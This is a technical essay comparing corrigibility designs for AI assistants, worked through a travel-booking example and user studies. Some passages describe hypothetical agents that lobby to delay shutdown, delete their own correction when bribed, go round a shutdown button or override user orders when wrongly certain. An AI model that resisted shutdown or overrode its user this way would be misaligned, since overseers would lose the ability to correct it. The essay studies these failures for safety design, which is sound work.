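Suppose the travel assistant has three such functions, which score whether the user can fly in the morning, whether she can fly in the evening, and whether her off switch works. Buying a non-refundable morning ticket uses up her budget and lowers the evening score from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 1/3. If the last evening seat is about to sell and the assistant places a hold on it, the evening score is 1 when it would otherwise have been 0. The penalty is again 1/3, because the formula counts gains and losses alike. If the assistant were instead rewarded for the user's empowerment, placing the hold would increase its reward.

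Yang and colleagues object that such measures can miss a loss of influence. If both flights remain available but the assistant picks one whatever the user says, the scores for the two flights stay the same even though her empowerment falls to zero. A designer can address this by choosing functions that depend on the user's actions. Nayebi's function for the off switch does so, since it scores 1 only if the assistant would shut down when the human told it to. The designer would need a similar function for every kind of control worth protecting, and a weight for the whole penalty.

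### A ledger of permissions

A large enough benefit can still outweigh any of these bonuses and penalties. Tang and colleagues also put weighted penalties on interruptions and questions, but they treat permission differently, keeping a ledger of what the user has authorised, for which purposes and until when. Only a verified event can change the ledger, such as the user giving consent, changing its scope or withdrawing it. Accepting a suggestion doesn't count, and neither does behaviour that makes her consent seem likely. The assistant may form a belief about whether she would agree, but cannot use that belief as permission.

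The ledger, written κ, and the assistant's belief *b* together define the actions it may choose from:

allowed(*b*, κ) = { *a* : κ permits *a*, and Pr_b(severe loss from *a* exceeds *H*) ≤ ε }

The designer or institution sets *H*, the largest acceptable loss, and ε, the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The assistant then picks the best permitted action within these limits. Staying silent is always permitted, and asking for authorisation can be permitted even when the action itself isn't.

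If the travel assistant is 99.9 per cent sure which flight the user wants, booking is worth 9.97 and asking is worth 9, but with no entry in the ledger it must still ask. Suppose the user then authorises it to book one flight for this trip before Friday. It may now book, but whether booking is wise still depends partly on how sure it is of her goal. At *p* = 0.6, booking the likelier flight is worth minus 2, so it would still ask which one she wants.

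The ledger condition in the formula does not depend on the assistant's beliefs, so an assistant that is sure of the wrong flight still can't book it without permission. The limit on severe losses is less robust because it relies on the assistant's own estimate of *p*. If a wrong booking counts as severe and ε is 0.001, an assistant with permission may not book at *p* = 0.985, but it may if it wrongly believes that *p* is 0.9999.

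A strict limit can also hurt the user. If the airline cancels her flight at night and one seat is left on the next, an assistant without permission to rebook has to wake her or lose the seat. She could authorise rebooking in advance if she foresees the problem, and the assistant may ask her at any hour if she can answer in time. In other emergencies, a designer has to accept some missed benefits or write an exception, which the assistant might apply too widely. Someone also has to decide what counts as verified consent, since a user who agrees to a vague request may authorise far more than she intended.

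### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's proposal keeps unapproved actions on the menu but makes them score worse than waiting. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five parts:

| Part, from highest weight to lowest | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing whether the off switch works |
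| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | The penalty for changing the auxiliary scores |
| Task | The ordinary usefulness of the outcome, between −*B* and *B* |

A ranking alone wouldn't be enough, because several lower parts could add up to more than a higher one. Nayebi therefore requires minimum gaps between the weights. For deference, the condition is

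α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅

where α₁ is the weight on deference, and α₃, α₄ and α₅ are those on truthfulness, low impact and the task. In the travel example, *B* can be 20, since no payoff is below −20 or above 10. Give the task a weight of 1, low impact 41, truthfulness 42 and deference 83. Acting instead of waiting loses 2 × 83 = 166 on deference. The most it could gain on the other three parts is 84 + 41 + 40 = 165, so the assistant waits even when it is certain of the flight.

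Formally, this is a very large soft penalty, and it works as a limit only because the task part has a maximum. If the designer underestimates that maximum, a big enough benefit can outweigh deference, whereas the ledger would still exclude the action. Errors in learning the five parts also weaken the guarantee. Nayebi shows that the chance of failure stays below the total error multiplied by a factor that grows as the margins between the weights shrink. In the travel example the margin is only 1, so a careful designer would widen it.

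Nayebi's assistant waits for approval whenever that option is available. In the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues, that policy gave an average payoff of 1, compared with 7/4 for the best arrangement. But Nayebi also lets the assistant send messages, and the task part gives it a reason to tell the user which version the code is for. If it does so truthfully, she can approve it in exactly the two cases where it helps, and the average rises to 2.

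More messages do not solve the problem of constant requests. Tang and colleagues' ledger can record a standing permission, but the single-step version of Nayebi's assistant seeks approval for each action, like the household robot that asks before picking up every mug. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible and still harm people on average. To show that his own design benefits them, he assumes that the human stops every action she expects to be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down is not harmful on average. A user who has approved fifty requests that day may not check the next one carefully enough for the first assumption to hold.

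### Making the agent indifferent to a stop

*Utility indifference* aims only to remove the agent's reasons for resisting or provoking a stop. Soares and colleagues (2015) propose that an agent with a shutdown button should shut down when someone presses it, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. The agent should also ensure that any agents it builds obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. According to Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered did not meet the requirement about building other agents.

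Holtman's own design gives the agent a normal reward function, R_N, and another for after the press, R_S. At the moment of the press, the agent also receives a correction:

*f* = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

V(R_N) is the value the agent could have expected if the button had stayed unpressed, and V(R_S) is the value it expects now that the button has been pressed. If carrying on is worth 9 to the agent and stopping is worth 0, the correction is 9 − 0 = 9. The agent expects a total of 9 whether or not the button is pressed, so it gains nothing by influencing whether that happens.

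Holtman tested this on a simulated agent that runs a car factory and predicts everything perfectly. Each petrol car adds 2 to the agent's score until the public presses a button to end petrol car production, and subtracts 2 afterwards. Each electric car always adds 1. The agent can also give up some production to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later. Without the correction, it lobbied for delay. With the correction, it built petrol cars until the public pressed the button after the sixth step, then accepted the change and switched to electric cars, even though it wasn't uncertain about anything. It did this however powerful its lobbying was.

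The correction leaves several other incentives in place:

- If pressing or disabling the button happens to increase production by even 1 per cent during that step, the agent will do one or the other.
- The agent won't give up a single petrol car to protect the equipment it will need for electric ones.
- It invests as if the press will never come. It spent the sixth step building an upgrade for petrol cars that it never got to use.
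- It is indifferent between building a second production line that it can stop and one that it can't.

Holtman's remedies add explicit penalties and physical safeguards. A penalty of 10,000 for letting the expected value under R_S fall too low makes the agent protect the equipment and build the production line it can stop. The penalty would not make the agent ensure that a line producing only petrol engines can stop, because R_S counts finished cars. To make tampering with the button harder, an operations centre could regularly send signed messages that permit normal production, and the agent would treat their absence as a press. The designer therefore has to specify both reward functions, a reliable way to detect the press, and what stopping means for everything the agent has built.

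Even then, indifference gives an assistant no reason to ask its user anything, or to spend its own resources repairing a broken stop button. Holtman offers indifference as one of several safety layers, added to the best normal goal a designer can write, and proves that it works only in environments without forces strong enough to break it. In one simulation, a bribe of six units of petrol-car production was enough to make the agent delete its own correction. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function raised the necessary bribe to about 5,000. But with such a large penalty, someone could extort cars from the agent by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat was not very credible.

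## Which design goes wrong by less when its model is wrong

A designer who sets a penalty, or estimates how often morning flyers ask about airport cafés, will rarely get the number exactly right. The two designs depend on different numbers and assumptions, so they fail in different ways. Depending on the failure, the user's loss can be small or as large as the value of the whole task.

### What each design has to get right

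A designer has to get three things right to rely on goal uncertainty and two to use an explicit autonomy term. The table shows one way each can fail in the invented travel example.

| Design | What has to be right | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal uncertainty | The set of goals includes the true one | She wants to take the train, but the assistant considers only flights |
| Goal uncertainty | The model of her behaviour is sound | It has the two percentages for the café question the wrong way round |
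| Goal uncertainty | The reward includes what she cares about besides the outcome | It books the right flight for a user who wanted to book it herself |
| Explicit term | The measure of autonomy tracks the control she wants | It counts seats instead of flights, so it protects her choice of seat |
| Explicit term | The weight matches what that control is worth to her | It leaves the booking to a user who wanted it done for her |

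An assistant with an explicit penalty for overriding the user still needs some estimate of what she wants, or it could not help her at all. The penalty only changes how readily the assistant acts on that estimate. A hard limit does not require the designer to choose a weight, but the designer has to describe correctly which actions to rule out.

### How much a wrong weight can cost

The loss from a wrong weight has a simple upper limit. The following derivation is elementary and original to this comparison.

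Let G(*x*) be what the outcome of option *x* is worth to the user, and let A(*x*) measure how much control the option leaves her. If each unit of control is worth *v* to her, the true value of the option is G(*x*) + *v*A(*x*). The assistant uses the weight λ instead of *v*, and picks the option *x*_λ that maximises G(*x*) + λA(*x*). Call the option that is really best for her *x**. Since the assistant preferred *x*_λ to *x**,

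G(*x**) − G(*x*_λ) ≤ λ × [A(*x*_λ) − A(*x**)]

Her loss is the true value of *x** minus the true value of *x*_λ. Substituting the inequality into that difference gives

loss ≤ (*v* − λ) × [A(*x**) − A(*x*_λ)] ≤ |λ − *v*| × (range of A)

where the range of A is the gap between the most and the least control that any option leaves her.

Any λ between 0 and *v* also does at least as well as no penalty. Without a penalty, the assistant picks the option with the highest G. A penalty makes it switch to an option with lower G only if λ times the extra control she keeps makes up for the loss in G. If control is worth *v* to her, and *v* is at least λ, the switch is at least as good for her as the assistant calculates. If λ is above *v*, the assistant may switch even when the extra control is worth less to her than the G she loses.

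In the travel example, suppose the assistant knows which flight she wants and cannot ask her anything. Booking it is worth 10. Leaving the job to her is worth 6 + *v*, where *v* is what she gains from booking for herself. With a penalty of λ on booking unasked, the assistant leaves the job to her if λ is above 4.

| *v* | λ | What the assistant does | Worth to her | Best option for her | Loss | Upper limit on the loss |
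|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Books | 10 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | Books | 10 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | Leaves it to her | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | Leaves it to her | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | Books | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | Leaves it to her | 8 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

When *v* = 5, a penalty of 3 is too small to change anything, but a penalty of 4.5 removes the loss. When *v* = 3, a penalty of 4.5 makes her worse off than no penalty would, even though 4.5 is closer to *v* than 0 is. A designer who can only guess at *v* should therefore guess low.

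This user can lose at most 4 from a penalty that is too large, because she can always book the flight herself, which is worth 6 to her. With no penalty, she loses *v* − 4 whenever *v*, the value she puts on control, exceeds 4, so her loss keeps growing with *v*. The comparison changes for someone who can't book the flight alone. If leaving the booking to her meant a missed trip worth −20, she could lose up to 30 from a large enough penalty.

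The derivation assumes that G and A are correct, that their values add up, and that the assistant finds the best option. If its estimate of G could be off by up to *e* for any option, the limit rises to 2*e* + |λ − *v*| × (range of A). Even a perfectly chosen weight (λ = *v*) therefore leaves the 2*e* that comes from errors in the assistant's model of the goal.

### Whether people value control for its own sake

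A penalty between 0 and *v* can exist only if *v* is positive. Economists have tested whether it is by measuring what people will give up to keep control of a decision. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated how likely each was to succeed. Based on those estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions if they had cared only about expected money. They did so in 64.9 per cent, and on average were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

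In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz developed a method for separating the value of making a decision from the value of its outcome. A large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit. In *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (2016), Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot found that people paid to control their own payoffs even when they had all the information they needed to earn the most. Overconfidence in their own ability did not explain this preference.

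If the travel assistant's user gave up the same share of a flight worth 10 as participants did in the quiz experiment, *v* would be between 0.8 and 1.5. That is well below 4, so the assistant should book the flight for her if it can't ask. If it can ask, and being asked gives her all the control she wants, asking is worth 9 + *v*, which is better than booking when *v* is above 1. The estimated range includes values above and below 1. These figures are only a rough guide, because betting on a quiz is very different from booking a flight, but they suggest that a small penalty is easier to justify than a large one.

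The designer's measure of A should also depend on what the user values about having control. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that distinguished three possible motives for valuing control: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive in either. If this holds for software, a user may get less from approving the assistant's proposal than from doing the job herself. An autonomy term that gave the assistant full credit for asking would then overstate how much control she has kept.

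### What users of assistive robots prefer

Robots that help people eat or pick things up offer a closer test, because they can take over more or less of a physical task. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robotic arm over three weeks, either steering it manually or supervising it as it worked autonomously. By the end, the two modes took about the same time. The autonomous mode required significantly less effort, but users' satisfaction did not increase correspondingly.

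*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, a 2010 conference paper by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, appears to describe the same trial in more detail. Manual users controlled the gripper's position and angle. In the autonomous mode, users clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. The paper reports that the autonomous mode was quicker as well as easier. On a questionnaire about the device's effect on their lives, scored from −3 to 3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the autonomous group 2.00.

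That difference is slight, and the paper reports no statistical test of it. Each person used only one mode, so nobody could compare the two. A more informative result is that in the autonomous group, people who had to give more commands were significantly less satisfied, while in the manual group satisfaction varied little with the number of commands. Kim and colleagues conclude that users tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the machine's. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but liked being in charge when they steered it themselves.

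Both groups chose which object to fetch, so the autonomous group gave up control only over how the arm reached it. The travel assistant's user might likewise care about choosing the flight but not at all about filling in the form.

Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested a feeding robot with ten people who had mobility impairments. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose how the robot picked up each piece of fruit, how it brought the fruit to her mouth, and when. Each of three other versions automated one of these choices. Participants leaned towards the low-autonomy version, but the differences were not statistically significant. Eight more people watched videos of the robot online, and their ratings did not differ significantly either.

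Even the trend is hard to interpret as a preference for control. The researchers deliberately built errors into some of the automated trials but not the low-autonomy one, and automating a single choice did not make the robot feel like less work. Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. One wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed. Another thought autonomy was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed if it failed to pick something up. An assistant that weighs the value of a question would do roughly what the second participant wanted, if it noticed the failure.

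People with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder impairments expected more of the robot. One participant with a robotic arm of his own said he would need about 45 minutes to steer it to bring him one piece of fruit. A penalty for overriding the user that suited someone who can eat unaided could leave him waiting a long time to eat.

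The clearest comparison is in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017). The paper tests the method described earlier, in which a robot arm moves in ways that suit several possible goals at once, against one that helps only once it is confident of a single goal. The first method gives more help, so the person has less to do.

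Ten people picked up objects from a table using both a method that helped throughout and one that waited before helping. The method that helped throughout was faster and needed less joystick movement, but users felt significantly less in control. One participant who had become quicker with it said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". When asked whether they would like to use each method, users gave the faster one an average of 4.1 out of 7 and the other 4.9. This difference was not significant, but the researchers had expected users to prefer the faster method.

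The second task was to spear a bite of food with a fork held by a robot arm, which is much harder with a joystick. Twenty-three people without disabilities took part, and the study added two methods, steering with no help and full autonomy. In every pair of methods, people felt less in control with the one in which the robot did more. Yet they ranked the method that helped throughout significantly above the one that waited until it was confident of the goal. The robot lacked that confidence 69 per cent of the time, so the method that waited gave little help with the hardest part, turning the fork to face the plate.

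On average, people ranked unassisted steering above full autonomy, but the difference was not significant. Some of that preference had little to do with wanting control for its own sake. The fully autonomous robot chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted. That is an error about the goal, which a penalty on autonomy would fix only indirectly. Another participant said the autonomous mode made them feel inadequate, which is closer to what *v* is meant to represent.

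A single positive *v* could explain both results. When a task is easy, help adds little to G, and a modest value of control outweighs it. When the task is hard, the help is worth more than the control people give up. But the preference in the easy task may be due to chance, and the two studies differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. None of the robot studies measures *v* precisely enough to set a penalty with it.

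A designer could avoid the problem by letting users set the level of help themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2016), Gopinath, Jain and Argall had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how much control a robotic arm shared with them, and all of them settled on a setting. Nobody has to write down what the user is trading off, so the designer doesn't need to know *v*. The method suits a person who uses the same arm every day better than one who asks an assistant to book a flight twice a year.

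### When the assistant leaves out something the user cares about

An assistant that relies on goal uncertainty can respect the value a user places on control only if its reward function can represent that value. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when a reward function leaves things out. In their model, a human orders a robot to take an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to comply. The reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as the price and length of a flight. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

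They measure two things. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows an order. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns on average compared with a robot that always obeys:

Δ = E[reward from the robot's action − reward from the ordered action]

The autonomy in the name is the robot's, not the user's. If the optimal robot's model is perfect, its Δ is never negative. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it learns her preferences and, in the long run, follows only her good orders. A human who makes more mistakes can eventually gain more from the robot, but it learns her preferences more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of them.

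Milli and colleagues simulated a human whose preferences depended on ten features. A robot whose model left out some of these features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but it still did better than the blindly obedient robot and eventually reached the greatest possible advantage over it.

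The explanation is that the robot follows an order only if some weighting of the features in its model would make that order the best choice. For example, a travel assistant's model might include only price and duration, and assume that everyone prefers cheaper and shorter flights. If the user orders a flight that is both more expensive and slower because her sister is on it, no weighting makes that flight the best choice, so the assistant will treat the order as a mistake. Adding features to the model gives the assistant more ways to explain an order, and so fewer grounds for overruling it.

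The feature missing from the assistant's model may be the user's control over the decision. Suppose a user with *v* = 5 tells the assistant to leave the booking to her. If the assistant's payoffs include only outcomes, it values complying at 6 and booking the flight itself at 10, whichever flight she wants. It then acts like an assistant with a penalty of 0, and more evidence about flights won't change that. Adding a feature for control, even with an unknown weight, lets the assistant take her request into account.

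The same paper examines a robot that is wrong about how often the human errs. One version picks the weights that make her past orders most probable, without using a prior belief about the weights. If it treats her as twice as error-prone as she is, it doubles all its estimated weights. This doesn't change how it ranks its actions, so it acts as it would with the right error rate. The theoretically optimal robot lacks this protection because it combines her orders with a prior belief about the weights. If it overestimates her error rate, it gives her orders too little influence.

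The protection would not extend to a fixed penalty. If every estimated weight doubles, a flight looks twice as valuable but a penalty of λ stays the same, so the robot chooses as if the penalty had been halved. A designer who adds an explicit penalty to learned weights therefore has to keep the two on the same scale.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it works out which action it would have chosen if it had received only that order. If the robot has the right features and ignores its prior, that action should nearly always match the order, because the robot has just fitted its estimate of what the person wants to that order. If the two often differ, its features probably can't account for what the person wants, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than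 the original when features were missing and equally well when none were.

A fixed rule makes the robot obey during those ten orders and after a failed check. Uncertainty over the wrong set of preferences could not have produced this obedience in either case. The paper recommends erring on the side of obedience until models are better, but all its evidence comes from simulated humans, who could easily give an order at every step.

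The feeding robot in Javdani and colleagues' study failed in a similar way. Its camera sometimes located a bite of food slightly wrongly, so the true position was not among the goals it considered. When users tried to correct the fork, the method that helped throughout the task kept pulling it back to the wrong place. The researchers suggest detecting such conflicts and reducing the assistance.

### When the assistant misreads what the user does

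Even with the right set of goals, an assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from a person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list the three most common models of how preferences lead to behaviour. The first assumes that people always choose the best option, the second that they are noisily rational, and the third is a related model called causal entropy maximisation. They point out that the true relationship is much more complex than any of these, so all three models are misspecified.

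Steinhardt and Evans, in a post republished on the AI Alignment Forum, explain that such errors can arise when an observer is wrong about what a person can do, what she knows, or what she is planning. For example, someone walks to a café and finds it closed. An algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours would infer that she wanted a walk, when she wanted a drink.

Their most detailed case concerns Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, because the only effect of waiting is a slightly lower reward. So an algorithm that assumes she is rational apart from random errors treats each day of delay as evidence that she doesn't care. After six days, it is very confident that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the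 work, it attributes the whole episode to a high rate of error and returns to roughly its starting estimate. A second algorithm, which allows for people giving too much weight to the immediate future, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

On the sixth day, an assistant using the first algorithm might cancel the time Alice had set aside for writing, believing that she wanted this. Its belief would have become less accurate as it observed her more. A large enough penalty for changing her calendar without being asked would make it check with her first.

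An algorithm can predict someone's actions well and still be wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does something boring for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. An algorithm that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. One that identifies her goal but makes small mistakes about how she pursues it may predict her actions less accurately. If a designer picks the more accurate algorithm, the assistant will offer her more boring tasks.

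Better models of people can help. Zhu and colleagues, whose assistant gives hints to forgetful users, describe someone who looks for her phone in seemingly irrelevant places because she has forgotten where she left it. Her search is sensible given what she remembers. An assistant that models her memory can recognise this, while a simpler one would treat her search as irrational. But the method assumes that the designer already knows how her memory fails. An assistant that models forgetting but not procrastination would still misjudge Alice.

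### Comparing the losses

If the assistant's estimate of G is correct and *v* isn't negative, a mistaken penalty weight λ can leave the user worse off than no penalty would by at most λ × (range of A). The designer chooses λ and usually defines A, so she knows this limit in advance. The loss from a mistaken belief depends on the task's stakes. In the travel example it can reach 30, the difference between the right flight and the wrong one, and the designer has no parameter she can lower to reduce it.

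A penalty can also protect the user when the assistant's belief is wrong, even if she attaches no value to being asked. Suppose the travel assistant can ask questions and is 98 per cent sure of the flight. It books if there is no penalty, but asks if there is a penalty of 0.5 for booking without asking. If its confidence is justified, booking is worth 9.4 on average and asking 9, so the penalty leaves her 0.4 worse off. If it is right only 80 per cent of the time when it is this sure, booking is worth 4 and the penalty leaves her 5 better off. On average, the penalty benefits her if the chance that the assistant is this overconfident exceeds 0.4/5.4, or about 7 per cent.

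So the best λ may be higher than *v*. The derivation above ruled this out only because it assumed a correct G. A higher penalty protects the user when G is wrong, but it also makes the assistant ask or do nothing more often, and how much harm that does depends on the task. For a reversible booking, a penalty adds little, since a mistake hardly hurts the user. For a payment she can't recover, the harm from asking or doing nothing is small compared with the loss the penalty prevents. When she depends on the assistant's help, as many users of robotic arms do, a penalty that is too large may be more dangerous than one that is too small.

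On these grounds, an assistant that has an honest estimate of its uncertainty and a small penalty for irreversible actions the user did not ask for will usually go wrong by less than one with either safeguard alone. Uncertainty leads the assistant to ask when asking is useful, and the penalty limits the damage if it is somewhat too sure. The argument is weaker for large penalties and for penalties on every kind of help. A penalty of 0.5 would also fail to stop an assistant that was almost certain the wrong flight was the right one.

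### Whether a penalty counts the same thing twice

A defender of goal uncertainty can object that the penalty is redundant. If the user values control, an assistant that learns her preferences will learn that too, so adding a penalty counts her preference for control twice.

The objection is correct when the assistant has learned *v* accurately. Suppose *v* = 3, the assistant has learned this, and it again knows the flight and can't ask. It values leaving the job to her at 9 and booking at 10, so it rightly books. If the designer now adds a penalty of 2, the assistant leaves the job to her and she loses 1. In general, if the assistant has learned a value of *v̂* for control, its total weight is *v̂* + λ, and the limit on her loss becomes

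|*v̂* + λ − *v*| × (range of A)

If G and A are correct, a penalty is certain to do no harm only if it is no larger than the shortfall *v* − *v̂*. For example, with *v* = 5 and *v̂* = 1, the assistant books when it should not, and a penalty of 3.5, which is below the shortfall of 4, corrects the error.

Ordinary behaviour may contain no evidence about *v*, which is a reason to expect a shortfall. Before she had an assistant, the user booked every flight herself, so each option she considered included the same *v*. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change how likely a noisily rational user is to choose each one. Her booking history is therefore equally likely whether *v* is 0 or 50, and an assistant that learns only from that history will keep its starting value for *v*, which is 0 if the designer left control out of the reward.

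The assistant can learn about *v* only from occasions when the user could have handed the task over. The betting experiments created such occasions on purpose. Everyday occasions are harder to interpret, since she may keep a task because she doesn't trust the assistant. If she believes it books the wrong flight one time in ten, handing over the booking is worth 7 to her, and she will do it herself if *v* is above 1. An assistant that assumes she trusts it completely would conclude that *v* is above 4. Unless it revised that estimate, it would keep leaving bookings to her even after it had become reliable and she had come to trust it.

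Owens and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking participants for their beliefs separately. A designer could do the same by having the assistant ask the user how often she expects it to get a booking wrong, and whether she would still want to book for herself if it never did. The penalty should then cover only the part of her answer that the learned reward leaves out.

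## What happens when the assistant becomes certain

An assistant that keeps watching its user and asking her questions eventually becomes certain of her goal, though it may be wrong. If it deferred only because it was unsure, it then has no reason to defer. It may also foresee this and stop deferring while it is still unsure.

### When the assistant is certain of the right goal

Once an assistant in a hidden-goal MDP gives one goal a probability of 1, it faces an ordinary MDP. An answer from the user could no longer change its choice, so it stops asking what she wants. It also stops learning what she wants, because every other goal now has a probability of 0, which a Bayesian update can never raise.

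If the travel assistant is right, it saves its user a question, and she is worse off only if she wanted to make the choice herself. An assistant that had learned she wanted to choose would treat that preference as part of her goal, and would still respect it when certain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that an assistant that knows the user's goal may still lack a key fact that the user has. Suppose the travel assistant is sure that the user wants to fly in the morning to reach a meeting, but thinks there is a probability *m* that the organisers have moved the meeting and told only her. Booking without asking is then worth 10 − 30*m* on average, and checking with her is worth 9. The assistant therefore checks with her when *m* is above 1/30, the same threshold as when it was unsure which flight she wanted.

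An assistant that is certain of its user's goal may still expect to make mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls an agent *settled*, as opposed to uncertain, if it sees no corrective value in human intervention, either as evidence about its goal or as a way of catching its errors. An assistant that is sure which flight the user wants but enters the wrong date 5 per cent of the time is therefore not settled. If a wrong date is as bad as a wrong flight, booking without asking is worth 8.5 on average. Showing the user the form first is worth 9 if she catches every mistake, and it remains the better choice as long as she catches more than two in three.

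Both reasons for checking with the user weaken as the assistant improves. If it can read her email, it will see that the meeting has moved and won't need to ask. If it enters the wrong date only 1 per cent of the time, booking without asking is worth 9.7, so it stops showing her the form. A user who relies on these reasons therefore has less say as the assistant becomes more capable, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

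### When the assistant is certain of the wrong goal

Suppose the user wants to take a morning train, but the assistant considers only the two flights and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. She sets an early alarm, orders an early taxi, asks about breakfast and arranges to meet someone for lunch at her destination. Each clue is three times as likely if she wants the morning flight as if she wants the evening one, so each triples the odds in favour of the morning flight. An unwanted flight is worth −20.

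The assistant books unasked when the odds exceed 29 to 1. The table shows what it would do if it had to decide after each clue, with and without a penalty of 2 for booking unasked.

| Clues so far | Odds for the morning flight | Expected worth of booking it | Choice without a penalty | Choice with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | −5 | Ask | Ask |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 | Ask | Ask |
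| 2 | 9 to 1 | 7 | Ask | Ask |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 8.93 | Ask | Ask |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9.63 | Book | Ask |

If the assistant asks after three clues, the user can tell it that she is taking the train. If it decides after four, it books a flight that it expects to be worth 9.63, and she gets −20. Its arithmetic is correct, and the clues do favour a morning flight over an evening one. They are just as likely if she is taking a morning train, but the assistant can't assign that goal any probability because it isn't on its list, so more clues only made it more confident that she wanted a morning flight.

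With the penalty, booking unasked is worth at most 8 to the assistant, even when it is certain, so it always asks. Having to answer loses the user 1 if the assistant would have been right, but being asked gains her 29 if it would have been wrong. On average, the penalty helps her if more than 1 in 30 of the bookings it prevents would have been wrong. The assistant already uses this threshold to decide when to ask, but it applies the threshold to its own estimate of its error rate, and that estimate is wrong here.

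She may still be able to correct the assistant after it has booked. Suppose she tells it to cancel, and it thinks someone who wants the evening flight is 100 times as likely to say this as someone who wants the morning flight. The odds of morning to evening become 81 to 100, so it asks which flight she wants and can learn about the train. But if it had given the morning flight a probability of exactly 1, her protest would not have changed its belief.

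In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Gleave imagines an assistant convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. If she asks for chocolate, it may conclude that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes. Another commenter argues that human mistakes are mostly harmless if the assistant knows exactly what kinds of mistakes people make and considers a wide enough range of goals. Problems arise when its model of those mistakes, or its initial belief about what people value, is wrong.

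### A programming error that the user cannot correct

The error may also be in the reward formula, where the user's answers cannot correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives a series of small counterexamples. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows the value of θ and tells the machine what to do, and the machine uses her instructions as evidence about θ.

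In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. Both possible results, 2 and 54, are better than the safe action, so nothing the machine learns about θ can change its choice. Even if the human gives the best possible instructions, the average outcome is −1.05. The table shows what happens as Carey adds a shutdown button and then tries to make it work.

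| Version of the game | What the faulty machine does when θ = 1 | Can the human achieve a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine judges for itself whether to obey the button | Ignores the order to shut down | No |
| A hard-coded rule makes it obey | Shuts down | Yes |
| The rule remains, but it can avoid the place where the button works | Goes round the button | No |
| It also receives a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a machine without the error | No, the average is 0 |
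| It instead receives what it expected to gain by continuing, and avoiding the button costs it 0.01 | Goes to the button and shuts down | Yes |
| It receives the same compensation, but avoiding the button gains it 0.01 | Goes round the button | No |

With the hard-coded rule, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky path. This earns 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. Once the machine can bypass the button, it does, because people sometimes press buttons by mistake. Compensating the machine for a shutdown is a simple form of utility indifference, and a gain of one hundredth is enough to make this fail. Holtman's car-factory agent had a similar weakness.

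A designer could tell the machine to defer whenever it is indifferent. But Carey points out that the compensation makes it indifferent wherever it can shut down, so it would always defer, and there would be little point in letting it act for itself.

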